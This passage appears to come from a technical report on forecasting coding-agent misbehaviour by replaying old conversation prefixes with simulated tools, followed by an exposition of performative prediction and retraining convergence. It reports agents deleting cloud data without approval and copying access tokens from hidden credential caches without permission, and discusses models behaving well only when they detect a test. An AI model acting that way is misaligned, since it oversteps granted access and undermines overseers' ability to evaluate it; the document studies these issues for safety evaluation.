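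Environment errors partly cancel when a developer simulates both models and takes the ratio of their simulated rates. Simulation put GPT-5.4's harassment rate at 36.5 per 100,000, when the real rate was 63.4, but it also put GPT-5.2's at 37.6, when the real rate was 56.0. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the simulated rates gives a better forecast for GPT-5.4, 54. For non-violent wrongdoing, the same correction makes the forecast worse, moving it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4. OpenAI compared two simulations in this way to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family. The same system card puts the median environment error for GPT-5.5 at 1.5-fold and reports that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for that model because it had since changed the simulation.

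### Why the old prefixes did little harm

A 2.5-fold error is small compared with the theoretical limits on how much a policy change can alter the frequency of a rare state, but it can still matter for an importance weight. In the coding example, this error would change the break-even loss for asking before every delete from 839 to about 335 or 2,100, depending on its direction.

Changing the model should also affect the frequency of hazardous situations less in chat than in agentic work. In chat, the user writes the requests, and the first prefix of a conversation contains nothing the old model wrote. Later prefixes contain its replies, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from the same company and probably answer most questions similarly. A coding agent's situation after a hundred commands, by contrast, depends largely on the commands it chose.

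The comparison of prefixes also measures more than the model's own influence. GPT-5.2's conversations ended on 31 January and GPT-5.4's began on 12 March, so differences between the prefixes reflect the models' earlier replies, users' reactions to the new model, and anything else that changed in those six weeks. Some of these effects may have offset each other.

In the earlier deployments, the rates of many faults changed from week to week even though the model stayed the same. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. Williams and colleagues had drawn their prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage, but concluded that the most recent weeks might have worked better.

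### Replaying a coding agent

Chat replies can be regenerated with few side effects. Agent runs are harder to replay because one run may include hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files, servers and network services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They took about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI's own employees, recorded with GPT-5.4, and regenerated the final turn with GPT-5.5. Another copy of GPT-5.4 produced the tools' responses. It had four aids:

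- the original trajectory, with every command the old agent ran and the response it got;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands that needed nothing from outside;
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

To test realism, the researchers showed a third model the real final turn and the simulated one in random order and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated turn in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell the two apart.

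The original trajectory is most useful while the new agent does what the old one did. If both run the same command in the same state, the simulator can return the recorded response, including any timeout or refused connection. These failures matter because unexpected tool errors often lead to misbehaviour. Once the new agent acts differently, there is no recorded response to copy, so the simulator has to construct one.

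Suppose the old coding agent took the shortcut through production, and the retrained one takes the careful route in staging. The old record contains nothing about the staging servers. If one of them has a misleading label, the simulator can't reproduce it unless the label appears in the code or in a service the simulator can read. It will probably generate a server with an accurate label instead, so the ambiguous delete that the careful route sometimes leads to will not come up. Importance sampling has a similar coverage problem, but here the gap is harder to notice because the simulator fills it with something plausible.

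A realistic trajectory can therefore still give the wrong hazard frequency. A better check is to replay GPT-5.4 on its own traffic and compare the misbehaviour rates in the replay with the real ones. OpenAI reports that the two matched "just about, within error bars".

OpenAI has used the method on later agents. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated turn passed as the real one in 42% of comparisons. The prefixes came from both GPT-5.5 and an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so they included situations that nearly the same policy had created. OpenAI ran both models on each prefix. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, and monitoring of real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. In one real case, a job could not read its cloud files, and the agent searched hidden credential caches and copied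 access tokens to another machine without permission. The PocketOS agent had searched for a token in much the same way.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI warns that these figures are a weak guide to customers' experience because its employees use agents differently.

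### The choice of starting point

The later a replay starts, the more of the old agent's choices it keeps. Suppose the coding agent chooses its route in one turn, and the user asks it to clean up in the next. A replay that starts at the second request gives the new agent whatever credentials the old one had loaded, so the new agent meets the ambiguous delete as often as the old one did. If it also fails as often once there, the forecast of wrong deletions will be 8.5 times too high, even with perfectly simulated tools.

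Starting at the first request lets the new agent choose its own route, instead of placing it in a situation the old agent reached, as a late start does. But the simulator then has to supply everything the agent finds along the way, and the user has to be simulated too if the session has several turns. These simulated responses may be inaccurate. For a hazard that depends on the route, the early start still seems better, provided the developer can check the simulated responses at the points that create the danger.

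Williams and colleagues simulate only one turn. For a coding agent, one turn can include a long series of commands, so the agent has some choice in how it does the task, but the simulation never includes the user's response to the new agent's work. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

At its present scale, the method cannot measure rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurred once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million would have about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the prefixes on which failures are likely and correcting for this afterwards. This is oversampling with importance weights, and it again requires knowing how often the new model would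 encounter those prefixes.

Old prefixes have a clear advantage over invented hazards because models seldom recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look safer in a staged hazard than it is. Developers who have to stage rare hazards could start from a real prefix and change as little as possible.

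### Prefixes from much older models

Williams and colleagues tested a much larger shift by having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 continue 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT data. The increase is surprisingly small for prefixes two or three years old, which suggests that much of what people ask a chatbot has stayed the same.

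The forecasts were least accurate for faults related to tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger for six such faults than for the rest. A few extreme ratios probably produced that figure, since the same post puts the average error over all its misalignment categories at 3.6-fold. Still, one would expect larger errors for these faults, because two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and hardly any resembled agentic work. WildChat's users also differ from today's in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the error comes from the change of model.

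### What people hand to better agents

As agents improve, people may give them harder tasks and more access, which changes how often hazards arise even if each task's danger stays the same. No published study isolates this effect, but several track how delegation changed while new models came out.

The clearest evidence of when users move to harder tasks comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes Cursor's study of developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, a period in which Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were released. Messages per user rose by 44%. Simple requests grew by 22% and complex ones by 68%. Developers first gave the better models more of the same work, and moved on to harder tasks only after four to six weeks.

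This delay matters for the 2.5-fold figure because Williams and colleagues stopped measuring GPT-5.4's behaviour 21 days after its release. If ChatGPT's users adapt at a similar pace to Cursor's, much of the change in what they ask for came after that, and the old prefixes may have become less representative than the study could detect.

Users of Codex have also become more ambitious. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. Between January and June 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold over the same months, so part of the change may come from who was using the tool. The study also supports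 OpenAI's warning about its internal simulations, because OpenAI's staff got 99.8% of their AI output from Codex instead of ChatGPT, while individual customers got 16.5%.

For hazards like the ambiguous delete, the kind of task matters more than its length. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) classified about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. If production credentials were a hazard only in deploying, configuring and running software, and at a constant rate per session, the rise in those sessions alone would make the hazard 1.5 times as common.

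Experienced users also supervise agents differently from new ones. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they were still watching. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust and better software contributed, as well as better models.

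Cursor recorded a faster change. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of developers using Cursor who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month, at about the time Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out. The timing does not prove that the new models caused the rise. But approval settings are part of the policy, so these users changed the policy when they changed their settings. A replay with last month's settings would forecast how the agent behaves under settings that many users had stopped using. Model developers could estimate how much this matters by repeating the comparison of old and new prefixes two or three months after a release, once users have settled into new habits.

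## Performative prediction: stable points, optimal points and the convergence of retraining

A replay or a reweighted log gives the hazard frequency of one new policy. If the developer retrains with that frequency as the weight, the result is another policy, which meets the hazard at a different rate. The developer can keep measuring and retraining, but the process may not converge, or may converge to a bad policy. *Performative prediction* studies this problem for any model whose deployment changes the data it later learns from.

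### Two ways for a model to suit its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2021) introduced the framework with examples such as a bank that predicts loan defaults. If the bank predicts a high risk, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that it becomes congested.

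Let θ stand for a model's parameters. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on an example z, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it produces itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z follows D(θ).

The parameters θ appear twice in the performative risk because changing them changes both the model's answers and the examples it is given. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

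Ordinary retraining takes only the first effect into account. It collects data from the current model θ_t, holds them fixed, and fits the next model to them:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z follows D(θ_t).

Perdomo and colleagues call this *repeated risk minimization*. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check whether a model is stable from that model's data alone. To check that it is optimal, the developer would need to know how well every other model would perform on the data that model would produce.

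The framework assumes that a model always produces the same data, regardless of when it is deployed or what came before it. This rules out drift from outside causes. It also rules out slow reactions, such as Cursor's users taking four to six weeks to move on to harder tasks, unless the developer waits for the reaction to finish before measuring.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

In the simplest example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model forecasts a coin toss from a signal x, which is +1 or −1. Its forecast of the probability of heads is ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the strength of the signal and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence on the coin. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails).

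Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. A developer who trains on tosses that no forecast has influenced gets θ = 0.2. Deploying that model makes the coin more biased, so the next round of training gives 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. The round after that gives 0.248, and further rounds approach μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, which is the stable model. The optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.333.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when x = 1 | True probability | Average loss |
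|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without feedback | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right for the coin it produces. The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated, but its loss is lower because more extreme forecasts make the coin more predictable. If the developer deployed the optimal model and then kept retraining it, θ would fall first to 0.267 and then towards 0.25. Retraining removes the exaggeration because it looks like an error in the data from any one deployment.

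The gap between the two models can be much larger. With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.6 and θ limited to at most 0.5, retraining again converges to 0.25, where the loss is 0.188. The optimal model is at the limit, θ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.1. When x = 1, this model forecasts heads with certainty, and the coin comes up heads 90% of the time. Convergence is therefore not evidence that the final model is close to the optimal one.

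### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if three conditions hold and the feedback is weak enough.

- *Strong convexity*: on every example, the loss curves upwards in θ at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative γ. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.)
- *Smoothness*: the gradient of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the example.
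- *Sensitivity*: the data distribution moves by at most ε for each unit of change in the parameters.

The third condition measures movement by the *earth mover's distance*, which is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. If G(θ) is the model that retraining produces from the data of θ, then

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable model from any starting point. If the ratio is 0.5, seven rounds bring the model at least 100 times closer to the stable one, but guaranteeing the same improvement at a ratio of 0.99 takes about 460 rounds.

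The proof compares two deployed models a distance Δ apart. Sensitivity limits the difference between their data distributions to εΔ, and smoothness limits the difference between the average gradients on those distributions to βεΔ. The gradient on the second distribution is zero at that distribution's best model, so the gradient on the first distribution is at most βεΔ there. (A best model at the edge of the allowed range needs a slightly different argument.) Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The two best models are therefore at most βεΔ/γ apart.

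In the coin example, the factor is 0.2. The distance from the stable model is 0.05 after the first round of training, 0.01 after the second and 0.002 after the third.

The theorem assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution and finds the exact minimum every time. With a finite sample in each round, the proof guarantees only that the models reach a small neighbourhood of the stable one. This version requires a factor below ½, and the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of features in each example, so the guarantee is useless for data as varied as an agent's conversations. If the developer takes a single gradient step per round instead of fully retraining, the proof also requires weaker feedback. As the steps become very small, the limit on ε approaches γ/(β + γ) instead of γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues leave open whether this difference is real or comes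 from their method of proof.

Under similar conditions, a stable model cannot be too far from an optimal one. If the loss changes by at most L_z for each unit of change in the example, then

‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

To prove the bound, let d be the distance between the two models. Because the loss is strongly convex, the optimal model's loss on the stable model's data is at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's. The optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's when each is evaluated on its own data. Moving the optimal model from its own data to the stable model's data therefore raises its loss by at least γd²/2. This increase is at most L_zεd, so γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, which gives the bound.

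In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, L_z is 2 (for θ between 0 and 1) and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.4. The actual distance is 0.083.

### What happens when a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can fail to converge however weak the feedback is, even though such a loss can still have a minimum that is easy to find in ordinary training. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the loss be βyθ, and let deploying θ produce the outcome y = εθ. If θ is positive, y is positive, and the next model minimises the loss at −1. That makes y negative, so the model after that is 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 and never reaches the stable model, which is 0. Any positive ε gives the same result, because the loss is linear in θ and its minimum is therefore at one end of the range whenever y is nonzero, however small y is.

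Adding γθ²/2 to this loss makes it strongly convex. Each model is then −(εβ/γ) times the one before, within the limits of the range. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the sequence becomes 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and approaches zero.

Too much sensitivity also prevents convergence. Suppose the loss is (y − θ)² and y = 1 + εθ. The best model for the current data is θ = y, so at ε = 1.1 retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, 2.1, 3.31 and ever larger values. The model θ = −10 is stable, but retraining from any other value moves away from it. At ε = 1, no stable model exists.

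If the distribution map has a jump, no value of ε satisfies the sensitivity condition. With the same squared loss and θ between 0 and 1, let y be 1 when θ is below ½, and 0 otherwise. Deploying 0 makes the outcome 1, so retraining gives 1, which makes the outcome 0, and the models alternate between 0 and 1 forever. There is no stable model, and every model in the sequence has the largest possible loss, 1. The optimal model, θ = ½, has a loss of ¼, and a developer could have kept it by not retraining.

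Jumps of this kind occur in practice whenever people act on a prediction only if it crosses a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite Wisconsin public schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff were much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

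### A simulated lender, and neural networks

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit dataset of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. The bank used logistic regression, a linear classifier, with a penalty on large parameters to make the loss strongly convex. To look less likely to default, applicants could change three of their ten features, including their number of open credit lines, from x to x − εθ. These changes did not affect whether they would default.

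Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small, but the models diverged when ε was large. In a smaller version with two features, the stable model was close to the optimal one when ε was small, and the models oscillated when ε was large.

The theorem's conditions were stricter than necessary. Of the values of ε in the main test, only the smallest, 0.01, satisfied the condition for full retraining. None satisfied the condition for single gradient steps, yet retraining with single steps also converged when ε was small. The applicants were real but their reactions came from a formula, so the simulation tests the mathematics and does not show how strongly borrowers respond to a bank.

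Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by describing a model by its predictions. Squared error is strongly convex in the predictions, and people usually react to a model's predictions rather than its parameters. Retraining then converges to a small neighbourhood of a stable model if the data shift little enough as the predictions change.

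They measure the shift with the *χ² divergence*, which is a problem for rare hazards because it squares the change in each probability and divides by the old probability. If a hazard goes from 1 in 10,000 examples to 1 in 10, that change alone adds about 100 to the divergence. If a hazard occurs under the new model but never occurred under the old one, the divergence is infinite. Requiring a finite divergence is much like the coverage requirement for importance sampling, and an agent that discovers a new dangerous shortcut would violate it.

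### When the feedback is strong

Retraining can fail once εβ/γ reaches 1, and no method can then find a stable model efficiently in general unless a large family of apparently hard problems is easy. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* by showing that finding a stable model is *PPAD-hard*. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone.

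For a stability error of δ, hard cases exist with a factor of at most 1 + δ/0.0147, which is about 1.1 at δ = 0.0015. If a developer accepts a larger error, hard cases still exist, but only with a factor further above 1. They can arise even with squared error loss and data that shift linearly as the model changes.

Anagnostides and colleagues also count how many rounds of deployment and retraining a method would need if it could choose freely which model to deploy next. In the worst case, this number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard.

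These are worst cases, and many problems with strong feedback are easy to solve. In the example where y = 1 + 1.1θ, two deployments are enough to determine the line and solve for the stable model, −10. Other methods can find a stable model efficiently when the factor is very slightly above 1. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that even plain retraining can converge under strong feedback if part of what the model predicts stays the same whatever model is deployed and the developer normalises or regularises each new model.

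Regularisation makes εβ/γ smaller by increasing γ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it can also remove the stable models worth finding. In the coin example, adding a penalty of θ² to the loss moves the stable model from 0.25 to 0.111. Its forecasting loss is then 0.213, which is worse than the 0.194 of the developer who ignored feedback. Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness result differently, by choosing at random among several models instead of looking for a single stable one.

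### Policies that change their environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the framework to agents that act over many steps. Deploying a policy π changes the environment's transition probabilities to P_π and its rewards to r_π. An automated car, for instance, may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. The policy π is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more reward in the environment π produces. It is performatively optimal if it earns the most reward when each policy is evaluated in the environment that policy produces.

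Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish performative effects from a policy's usual effect on its data, which is only to change which states the agent sees. In the coding example, taking the careful route more often has the usual effect, but the effect would be performative if operators trusted the careful agent with broader credentials.

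Mandal and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Whenever θ is above zero, b has the higher reward, so retraining drops a entirely. The resulting stable policy has an average reward of ½. Taking a in a quarter of cases would raise the average to ½ + ε/8, because it increases the reward for b. A coding agent that sometimes spent an episode correcting server labels would be in a similar position. In a retraining environment where the labels were already correct, this work would only use up time, so retraining would remove it.

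The convergence theorem assumes that transitions and rewards change smoothly with the policy. It applies to an objective with an added penalty that discourages the agent from concentrating its time on a few states and actions. If the penalty is strong enough relative to how much the environment reacts to the policy, repeated retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective. When the reaction is very weak, a suitable penalty also makes that policy nearly optimal for the original objective.

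The theorem can require a very large penalty. With ten states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed rewards and a transition sensitivity of only 0.001, the penalty's strength must exceed about 190,000. If the agent can earn at most 1 per step, the penalty would then be at least 20,000 times the largest possible total reward, so the agent would spread out its time almost regardless of reward. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 would multiply the required strength by another 10,000.

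Retraining did much better in the experiments. One agent steered across a grid, losing 0.01 of reward for an ordinary square and 0.5 for a hazardous one. Other agents adapted to its policy and could override its moves by giving up some reward. With a penalty strength of only 1, retraining failed to converge when the other agents reacted very sharply to small changes in the policy. When they reacted more gently, it converged if the penalty was strong enough, and a stronger penalty made it converge faster. In these runs, the steering agent knew exactly how the others had reacted. When it had to learn the new environment from its own episodes, it reached only a neighbourhood of the stable policy, and the guarantee for that case also requires coverage.

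### Hazard weights in a fixed environment

How often a coding agent meets hazards can change a great deal without any performative effect in this sense. Suppose the servers, credentials and users' requests stay the same whatever policy the developer deploys. If retraining plans over complete episodes and finds the best policy for this environment, the result does not depend on which policy was running before. A second round returns the same policy, which is both stable and optimal. The agent visits different states under different policies, but planning over complete episodes already accounts for this.

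The performative problem appears when retraining treats the visited states as given data, which is what frequency-weighted scenario training does. Let ℓ_H(θ) be the loss in the hazardous situation and ℓ_O(θ) the loss in all others. The weighted method chooses

θ_{t+1} to minimise h(θ_t) · ℓ_H(θ) + (1 − h(θ_t)) · ℓ_O(θ),

whereas full planning chooses

θ to minimise h(θ) · ℓ_H(θ) + (1 − h(θ)) · ℓ_O(θ).

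In the first expression, the hazard frequency is fixed at the value the developer measured on the last agent, whereas in the second it changes with each policy under consideration. The weighted method is therefore repeated risk minimization, with the mix of scenarios as D(θ), even though nothing outside the agent has reacted to the agent.

A version of the coding example shows the difference. Let θ be a level of caution between 0 and 1 that the agent must apply in every situation. Greater caution makes the agent less likely to take the shortcut, so h falls linearly from 0.0101 at θ = 0 to 0.00119 at θ = 1. Let the loss be 300(1 − θ)² in the hazardous situation and θ² elsewhere, where caution only slows the agent down.

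The first round of training uses the old weight, 0.0101, and gives θ = 0.75. That agent meets the hazard less often, so the next round lowers the weight and gives 0.50. Further rounds give 0.63, 0.58 and 0.60, and the sequence approaches 0.59.

| Policy | Caution θ | Hazard frequency h | Average loss per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round, with the old weight | 0.75 | 0.0034 | 0.628 |
| Stable | 0.59 | 0.0048 | 0.590 |
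| Optimal (full planning) | 0.64 | 0.0044 | 0.579 |

Remeasuring the frequency removes most of the excess loss caused by the old weight. The stable agent is still slightly too careless, because the weighted objective does not reflect that caution makes the hazard rarer. Its gradient again lacks the second term, f∇h.

Retraining converges quite fast in this example, even though the convergence theorem does not cover it. Each round cuts the distance from the stable policy to about 45% of its previous value. With a hazardous scenario and an ordinary one counted as one unit apart, ε is 0.00891, β is 600 and γ is 2, so the guaranteed factor is 2.67, above the 1 needed for convergence. The guarantee fails because β reflects the steepest loss, from the hazard, while γ reflects the flattest, from ordinary work. The bound on the distance between the stable and optimal policies is also 2.67, on a scale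 that only runs from 0 to 1. Severe, rare hazards are an awkward case for this theory because a large penalty for harm raises both β and L_z without raising γ.

With many steps, the two methods differ in which policy's visits they use to weight the states. Mandal calls a policy *locally stable* if no other policy looks better when each state is weighted by how often the deployed policy visits it. A policy is *globally stable* if no other policy looks better when each state is weighted by how often that other policy would visit it. In both cases, the visits take place in the environment that the deployed policy produced. Global stability corresponds to full planning in that environment, and local stability to improving the policy's actions while the states keep their old frequencies.

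Mandal illustrates the gap with a chain of stages that an agent must survive. Suppose there are 20 stages, each with two actions, one always safe and the other ending the episode in failure 10% of the time. An agent that picks at random survives each stage with probability 0.95 and the whole chain with probability 0.36. Always choosing the safe action would raise the latter to 1, a gain of 0.64. Adding up the safe action's advantage at each stage, weighted by how often the random agent reaches that stage, predicts a gain of only 0.38. The prediction is too low because these weights undercount the later stages, which the safer agent always reaches.

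Even a local test is stricter than much scenario training, because it counts everything that follows from an action. The shortcut would lower the agent's score because of the deletions it leads to. Short scenarios that score only the immediate decision would leave those deletions out.

Retraining on visited states can also be unstable in imitation learning, where the environment is fixed. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng, 2018) studies a method that alternates between running the current policy and training the next one on all the data collected so far. The method guarantees at least one good policy in the sequence, but the sequence does not always converge, and the last policy may not be good. Cheng identifies a condition for convergence and shows that regularisation can stabilise the process.

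### Thresholds in an agent's behaviour

The theorem's sensitivity condition is the most doubtful one for a coding agent. It requires that a small change in the model have only a small effect on the data, but agents choose between discrete actions, and a slight change in preference can switch an agent from one action to another.

Suppose the agent scores its two routes, and s is the shortcut's score minus the careful route's. It takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s/T)), where T is the *temperature*, which controls how random its choices are. The hazard frequency h changes fastest when the two scores are equal, at a rate of 0.0198/(4T) per unit of s. This rate is about 0.005 at T = 1 and 0.5 at T = 0.01. At T = 0, the agent always takes the route with the higher score, so an arbitrarily small change in s can move h from 0.0002 to 0.02. The distribution map then has a jump, as in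 the example that alternates between 1 and 0.

Mofakhami and colleagues describe the model by its predictions. If the predictions are the scores, this would not remove the jump, which occurs between the score and the action. If they are the action probabilities, the hazard changes gradually with them, but the probabilities jump as the parameters change.

The software and people around the agent also add thresholds. A filter might block every command above a certain risk score, or a company might give an agent production access once it passes a fixed number of tests. Mandal notes that sensitivity assumptions are hard to verify in general and can fail when other agents choose their best response to a policy, since a best response can change abruptly.

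Averaging over many users and tasks may smooth some of these jumps. If the scores differ from task to task, a small update will switch the route in only a few tasks at a time, so h may change gradually even at T = 0. A developer could check this by measuring how often the agent takes the shortcut at closely spaced training checkpoints. If that frequency jumps sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, the next measured weight may push the agent back across the same threshold.

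## When re-estimation cycles or settles on a poor policy

Repeated retraining can cycle when the agent's behaviour jumps at a threshold, or when its response is smooth but strong enough. It can also settle on a policy much worse than others available to the developer. Both can happen even when every measurement is exact.

### Overreacting to the last measurement

Suppose that the more weight training gives to hazards, the more cautious the coding agent becomes everywhere, including in its choice of route. After each round, the developer measures the hazard frequency h and uses it as the weight for the next round. Let the shortcut probability respond as follows:

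next p = 0.6 − b × (last measured h), kept between 0 and 1.

Here 0.6 is the shortcut probability the agent would have if hazards had no weight, and b is how strongly it responds. The rule is an assumption for illustration. No published study has measured this response in a real coding agent, and it is unlikely to be linear. The hazard frequency still follows h = 0.0002 + 0.0198p, and the first agent has p = 0.5.

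| Round | h with b = 25 | h with b = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 1 | 0.0071 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.0086 | 0.0118 |
| 3 | 0.0078 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.0082 | 0.0118 |
| Later rounds | settles near 0.0081 | keeps alternating |

With b = 60, the first measurement makes the agent stop taking the shortcut. The developer then measures h = 0.0002 and cuts the weight on hazards about fiftyfold, so the next agent takes the shortcut in 59% of episodes. Each agent is trained on a measurement that was correct for the previous agent but is badly wrong for its own behaviour. The careless agent in this cycle always trains with a hazard weight 59 times too small for how it behaves.

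To find where the cycling starts, substitute the rule for p into the formula for h:

next h = 0.0002 + 0.0198(0.6 − bh) = 0.01208 − 0.0198b · h.

The stable frequency, which reproduces itself, is h* = 0.01208/(1 + 0.0198b). Subtracting it from both sides gives

next h − h* = −0.0198b · (h − h*).

Each round therefore reverses the direction of the error and multiplies its size by 0.0198b. The loop converges if 0.0198b < 1, that is, if b is below about 50.5. The convergence theorem for repeated retraining has the same form, where 0.0198 is how much the data change when the agent changes and b is how much the agent changes when the data change.

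A stable policy still exists at b = 60, with p = 0.269 and h = 0.0055, but retraining moves the agent away from it. The instability can take many rounds to become visible. If the first agent had p = 0.27, the swings would need about thirty rounds to reach their full size, and the developer would see hardly any movement in the first ten.

The value of b rises with the penalty for a wrong deletion and with the amount of training in each round, and falls if the developer penalises the new model for moving away from the old one. It also depends on how far caution learned in hazardous situations spreads to the rest of the agent's work. A developer can estimate b from two rounds of retraining by dividing the change in p by the change in the measured frequency, h. With b = 25, h first falls from 0.0101 to 0.0071, and the resulting p then rises from 0.348 to 0.423, which gives an estimate of about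 25.

Sampling noise can keep the frequency moving even when b is below the limit. *Pathologies of Approximate Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2011) separates failures due to approximation from failures due to simulation noise, and a retraining loop can have both. Suppose the developer measures h on 10,000 episodes per round. With b = 25, noise makes the true frequency vary around 0.0081 with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. With b = 48, the standard deviation is 0.0024 around a stable value of 0.0062, so the hazard can easily be twice as common in one round as in the next.

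### Two policies that keep replacing each other

The coding loop cycles because of a response rule that somebody chose. A loop can also cycle without such a rule, because training weights errors by how often the current policy meets each situation. The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, which is closely related to repeated retraining. Perdomo and colleagues interpret repeated retraining as a form of off-policy learning.

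*Policy iteration* alternates between two steps. The first estimates the *value* of every state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state under its current policy. The second uses those values to create a new policy that takes the best-looking action in each state. With exact values, this leads to an optimal policy. In large problems, developers have to approximate the values with a formula that has fewer parameters than there are states. They usually fit this formula by weighting each state by how often the current policy visits it.

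*Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2000) gives an example with four states in a row, numbered 0 to 3. The action R moves the agent one state to the right with probability 0.9 and one to the left with probability 0.1, and L does the reverse. A move off either end leaves the agent where it is. The agent earns 1 in each of the two middle states and nothing at the ends. Four letters describe a policy, one for each state, so RRRR tries to go right from every state. The optimal policy is RRLL, which stays near the middle and earns 0.90 per step on average. RRRR earns only 0.11 because it spends most of its time at the right-hand end.

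The value estimate has to be a parabola, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x², where x is the state number. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of RRRR and two ways of fitting them are as follows.

| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of RRRR's time | 0.00113 | 0.01096 | 0.09913 | 0.88879 |
| True value | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.04 | 0.97 |
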